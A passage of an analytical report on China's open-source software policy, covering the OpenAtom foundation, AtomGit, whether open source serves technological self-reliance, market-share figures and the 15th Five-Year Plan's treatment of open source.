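Cheung is therefore right that OpenAtom is not independent of the Chinese state, mainly because of its origins and leadership. This does not mean that its projects are unsafe or that MIIT makes their technical decisions. Huawei's competitors care most about whether Huawei can change the rules alone, and a foundation close to the ministry may be good at preventing that.

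### A route to state buyers

China Policy gives a more practical explanation of why OpenAtom matters. State buyers and Huawei's rivals are both wary of software that a single company controls, and a project looks more like shared infrastructure once its owner donates it to OpenAtom. The foundation then builds a community around the project, trains developers and brings in other companies. This makes the project easier for CESI to standardise and for state-owned companies to buy. OpenAtom also sits on national standards committees and is helping to draft a standard for platforms that host open-source AI models.

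In China Policy's view, this makes OpenAtom part of China's "procurement infrastructure", though not a regulator. The argument is plausible because, without formal rules on buying open-source software, a cautious purchasing manager has reason to treat the foundation's name as reassurance. However, China Policy doesn't document any purchase made this way. State-owned companies in energy, telecoms and finance have adopted openEuler, but Huawei's engineers and salespeople may have done more than OpenAtom to persuade them.

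This arrangement also gives the foundation responsibility. openKylin (2025), the governance policy of a desktop operating system, describes the project as "incubated and operated by" OpenAtom. A state buyer would reasonably expect the operator to keep it running if the project's main corporate backer lost interest.

### AtomGit and the national AI community

AI has prompted MIIT's clearest endorsement of OpenAtom since the plan period drew to a close. At a meeting of industry officials in Beijing on 28 July 2025, the ministry called for a "national-level" open-source community for AI, according to GMT8 Press' *MIIT* (2025). The 2021 plan had used only the weaker word "domestic" for foundations.

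In June 2026 vice-minister Xiong Jijun set out the ministry's next steps at OpenAtom's conference. Xiong called for more open-source work in AI, basic software and industrial software, and better ways to turn community code into commercial products. Xiong also wanted better security rules and a greater role for Chinese companies in international governance. Most of this repeats the 2021 agenda, but with more emphasis on commercial products.

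At a State Council press conference on technology and commerce on 19 October 2026, Wei Wei, the head of MIIT's science and technology department, listed "building the AI open-source community AtomGit" among the achievements of a programme to bring AI into manufacturing. The list also included a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan. *国新办新闻发布会｜工信部提及AtomGit* (2026), a promotional article, reproduces the remark and describes a site that now offers AI models, datasets, tools for building AI agents and computing power as well as code hosting.

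AtomGit is probably the community the ministry had in mind in 2025, but Wei did not call it "national-level" or mention OpenAtom. Wei also did not say that developers must use it. Alibaba helped to build AtomGit but has its own site for AI models, ModelScope, which one of OpenAtom's deputy chairs helped to promote. AtomGit will have to compete with ModelScope for developers, but an official who wants to fund AtomGit can now quote the ministry.

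## The case for open source as a route to self-reliance

In the 2021 plans, support for open source and the goal of self-reliance appear in separate passages, but researchers outside the ministry connected them. Long and colleagues called a national system of open-source innovation an important route to technological self-reliance, and Arcesati and Meinhardt thought the government wanted a domestic open-source ecosystem for much the same reason. The idea sounds odd at first because published code is available to everyone, including rivals.

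### Self-reliance, control and autarky

A self-reliant country can still import software, as long as it could cope if the imports stopped.

Self-reliance is a goal for a whole country, while "secure and controllable" describes a particular product. A product can satisfy one without the other. A Chinese database full of security flaws adds to self-reliance but is not secure. A foreign program could arguably count as controllable if a Chinese bank has the code, has checked it and employs people who can maintain it.

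Neither plan proposes autarky, which means doing without foreign trade. The self-reliance part of the national outline also calls for joining global innovation networks and opening more state research programmes to foreigners. In the software plan, MIIT wants foreign software companies to invest in China and multinationals to set up research centres there. Gou Husheng, who chairs a large state-owned consulting company, set out the official position in a Party journal in 2025. According to China Policy's summary, he argued that a country that cooperates without its own core technology becomes dependent, but that China would become a "technology island" if it closed itself off.

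The software plan never uses the official phrase for technological self-reliance (科技自立自强). It uses a similar term, "independent and controllable" (自主可控), in a section on research alliances and innovation, but not in the paragraph on open source.

### Five premises

The argument that open source leads to self-reliance depends on five premises. MIIT stated the problem and proposed the policy, and analysts supplied most of the reasoning connecting the two.

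| Premise | Who states it |
|---|---|
| China's software supply chain could break | The software plan |
| Most software contains open-source code | The software plan |
| Published code stays usable, but foreigners may control its hosting, updates and rules | Analysts |
| Chinese foundations, platforms and licences reduce this exposure | Analysts. The plan supports these things without giving this reason |
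| China can build them and keep foreign contributors | Nobody argues it in full, but the plan assumes it by asking for both |

### Could anyone cut off published code?

The American export exemption that Arcesati and Meinhardt described covers open source because the code is already public. An embargo that kept this exemption would stop sales of proprietary programs but would not restrict Linux, so the fear of a broken supply chain seems to apply least to open source.

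Sanctions can still restrict services, as Wang Xiaodong, then a department head at China's National Information Centre, argued in a 2021 article. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and falls under US jurisdiction, and China has limited representation in the Linux Foundation. Wang warned that sanctions could cut off updates overnight. This probably overstates the risk for a public project, since someone in a third country could pass on a copy. A Chinese developer would more likely lose the account needed to report problems and propose changes, and would have to check that second-hand copies were genuine.

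Wang also worried that Google's own engineers have an advantage that no licence can remove. Google designs its AI chips and its TensorFlow framework to suit each other, so outsiders are at a disadvantage even with exactly the same code.

MIIT is right that most software builds on open source, but some of China's worst gaps are in finished products whose source code is secret. MERICS's *Software industry + Labor gap + Big data* reports that Germany's SAP and the US company Oracle held over 90% of the high-end market for production-management software. These products may well contain open-source components, but a factory that lost access to the products couldn't rebuild them from those components. Open source helps here only indirectly, by giving a Chinese competitor a free operating system and database to start from.

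### The cost of a separate version

Anyone may copy an open-source project and develop the copy separately, which programmers call forking. The copy is free and at first works as well as the original. But when the original's developers fix a security flaw, the people who run the copy have to adapt the fix to their own version and test it. As the versions diverge, each fix takes more work, and eventually programs written for one may not run on the other. A country that forked all its important software at once would need a huge number of engineers just to maintain the copies.

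Chinese companies have mostly avoided this burden by forking projects only when they have to. Kubernetes, which came from Google and manages large applications across many computers, holds around 70% of the Chinese market, according to China Policy. Chinese companies sell tools and support for it, and the biggest of them are among its largest contributors. If users lost access to the project, they could keep running the version they have.

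Forking is a good answer to the objection, but it requires engineers who understand the code well enough to take it over. The best way to train them is to let them work on the original project. Officials who discourage work on foreign projects for the sake of independence may therefore make a future fork harder.

Moving a foundation to a neutral country can also reduce exposure to American law. The organization that oversees RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a chip carries out, moved from the United States to Switzerland for this reason. China Policy reports that Chinese influence in the organization continues to grow. American members must still obey American law, but RISC-V's Chinese users gained some protection without building a rival standard.

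### Swapping Google for Huawei

A Chinese phone maker that moved from Android to OpenHarmony would rely less on Google and more on Huawei, a direct competitor. The government might see this as progress even if the phone maker did not.

China Policy notes that most Chinese open-source projects depend on a single company to build and maintain them. OpenAtom's rules and the right to fork protect rivals against a change of terms, but don't give them the engineers to maintain a fork. If Huawei lost interest or ran short of money, several layers of China's software could suffer at the same time.

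A better safeguard is for other companies to employ core developers for each project. A foundation can encourage this by requiring reviewers from several organisations, as OpenAtom does before a project graduates. Chinese foundations therefore reduce exposure to foreign decisions more clearly than they reduce dependence on one supplier.

### Can the state direct volunteers?

Arcesati and Meinhardt warned in 2021 that developers would lose valuable exchanges with foreigners if the government forced them to use Chinese platforms, and that some talented people might leave. They recalled that China outraged its programmers in 2013 by temporarily blocking GitHub over a plug-in that helped people buy train tickets. Censors were also wary of GitHub projects that archived dissenting opinions, for instance about Covid-19.

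Contrary to their fears, the government encourages developers to use the global platforms, partly because contributing to them brings influence, according to China Policy.

The Chinese government has, however, tightened control over open-source communities at home. The internet regulator's "clear and bright" (清朗) campaigns, which began as clean-ups of online content, now cover these communities. Hosts can face penalties if they fail to verify users' identities, maintain emergency procedures or promptly remove problematic datasets and AI models. The identity checks would probably deter foreign programmers who want to make only a small correction. China Policy expects the compliance burden to fall hardest on Chinese developers and small firms, which open source was supposed to help.

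Fu Hongyu of the Alibaba Research Institute has argued that open-source AI should face lighter rules because outside scrutiny helps a community find flaws faster. Alibaba publishes many open models and would benefit from such rules, but the point about scrutiny is reasonable.

In June 2026 vice-minister Xiong Jijun said that MIIT would help the world's top open-source projects and developers come to China, China News Service reported. The ministry evidently wants foreigners to take part, but Xiong gave no figure for how many do. The premise that China can keep its foreign contributors has the least evidence.

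### Market share

Chinese projects have had very uneven success. The figures in the table come from China Policy.

| Field | Chinese projects | Foreign projects |
|---|---|---|
| Newly installed server operating systems in China | openEuler: 50.2% in 2024, 57.3% in 2025 | No separate figure |
| AI frameworks, share of use by Chinese developers | PaddlePaddle and MindSpore: about 11% each | PyTorch and TensorFlow: about 64% together |
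| Code hosting | Gitee: about 14 million users | GitHub: about 150 million |
| AI model hosting | ModelScope: about 170,000 models | Hugging Face: over 2 million |

China Policy does not name the original source of these figures, so they are best treated as rough. It doesn't explain whether openEuler's share includes commercial systems that other companies build from openEuler. The share covers only new installations, and companies keep servers for years, so openEuler's share of all servers in use is probably lower.

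Even so, the contrast between servers and AI frameworks is too large to dismiss, and compatibility is one likely reason for it. openEuler is a version of Linux, so a company that already uses Linux can usually move its programs without rewriting them. A researcher who moves from PyTorch to MindSpore has to learn a new tool and adapt old code. Arcesati and Meinhardt predicted this difficulty in 2021, writing that PaddlePaddle would need to attract developers who had long ago settled on American frameworks.

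The buyers also differ, since a state-owned company can choose one operating system for thousands of servers, while AI researchers often pick their own tools. MERICS mentioned reports that China would remove all foreign hardware and software from government offices and public institutions. Purchasing policy may therefore explain some of openEuler's growth, and the same policy might have helped a proprietary Chinese system too. Open source still mattered because it let Huawei start from Linux instead of writing an entire operating system.

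Gitee has nearly tripled in size since early 2021, but GitHub grew almost as fast, and Gitee is still about 9% of its size. The comparison is a little unfair, since GitHub serves the whole world. China Policy regards Gitee mainly as a backup in case China loses access to GitHub. For that purpose, the number of users matters less than whether Gitee holds current copies of the projects that Chinese companies need.

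AI models are China's greatest open-source success. China Policy counts seven Chinese models among the world's top ten open-source models. China protects their home market by prohibiting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but that cannot explain their popularity abroad. Gou credits them with breaking the monopoly of closed American systems, but also acknowledges that much of the foundation of Chinese AI came from foreign frameworks. Chinese developers therefore did very well in AI while most of them were still using American tools, which is strong evidence for the benefits of open source but much weaker evidence that it has made China independent.

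Heavy industry has begun to adopt OpenAtom's projects too. In November 2026, two state-owned energy companies launched their own versions of Dianhong, an operating system for industrial equipment that the foundation oversees. ChinaTechNews' *China Is Now Running Nuclear Power Plants and City Heating on Open-Source Software* (2026) reports that systems using the nuclear company's version are operating at the Daya Bay nuclear base, where the software connects on-site equipment with business applications. Despite its headline, the article doesn't say that the software controls a reactor. In Tianjin, the heating company's platform brings equipment from different manufacturers under one interface, a benefit that shared software can provide regardless of where it was developed.

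On this evidence, open source makes it cheaper to replace foreign software when large buyers want to switch and the Chinese version stays compatible with what people already use. It has done much less to move developers away from tools and websites they chose themselves.

### Results against the 2025 targets

The government says in its draft of the next plan that it met the main targets of the 14th Five-Year Plan. Sinocism's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* is a machine translation of the draft into English. Core digital industries exceeded 10.5% of GDP, according to the draft, against a goal of 10% in the 2021 outline. The draft's review of the period gives no figure for software revenue, so the government's claim does not show whether the software industry reached MIIT's target of 14 trillion yuan.

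That target was not especially demanding, since it required revenue to grow by about 11.4% a year, compared with 13.8% a year over the previous five years. MIIT also set a minimum growth rate of 12%, at which revenue would have reached about 14.4 trillion.

Revenue is also a poor measure of self-reliance. A company that maintains foreign databases adds to the total just as one that writes its own does. A hospital that replaces a paid program with a free one may reduce the total while becoming less dependent on its supplier.

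Without a definition of influence, nobody can say whether MIIT met its target for open-source communities. The closest thing to an official verdict is Xiong's claim, in a June 2026 speech, that China was among the world leaders in the number and growth of open-source participants and that a group of good projects was active internationally. The news report of the speech doesn't identify which communities had met the target. openEuler and OpenHarmony are the obvious candidates, but openEuler's 57.3% is a share of the Chinese market and doesn't measure its influence abroad.

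Whether China met the target of more than ten high-quality projects also depends on how quality is defined. China passed it easily if admission to OpenAtom's incubator is enough, but only two OpenAtom projects have graduated. Good projects also exist outside the foundation.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026, the National People's Congress approved the *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), which covers 2026–2030. Technological self-reliance has moved from an opening paragraph to the title of a whole part. Open source is still in a separate part, on digital development, where the government promises to build up an "open-source system" (开源体系) and improve how it operates.

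The wording is broader and less specific than in 2021, and it omits the earlier details about communities, the law and companies' source code. The plan still supports innovation consortia, but it now describes them as groups led by technology companies and no longer links them to open-source communities.

The change is clearest in AI. In 2021 the table of frontier technologies called for open-source platforms such as deep learning frameworks. The equivalent entry now calls for high-performance AI chips and a reliable stack of basic software, and doesn't mention open source. Another chapter calls for an "independent and controllable" ecosystem of hardware and software. The government also lists basic software, along with chips and machine tools, among the fields where it wants decisive breakthroughs through "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施).

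The plan's box on AI includes open source under global cooperation. The government wants an open-source technology system and communities that are open to the world. The economist Martin Chorzempa notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the more direct promise to "support the development of open-source AI communities" comes from the government's annual work report. He also counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the old one.

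Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, another contributor to the forum, thinks the new plan focuses more on security than the previous one, and points out that officials drafted the earlier plan before the broad American chip controls that began in 2022. Those controls may explain why the government now treats chips and basic software as the urgent part of self-reliance, and open source more as a way to win users and partners abroad.

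The companies that publish the models have much of the say over how open they are. Chorzempa observes that nothing in the plan prevents Alibaba and other AI developers from keeping more of their work closed.
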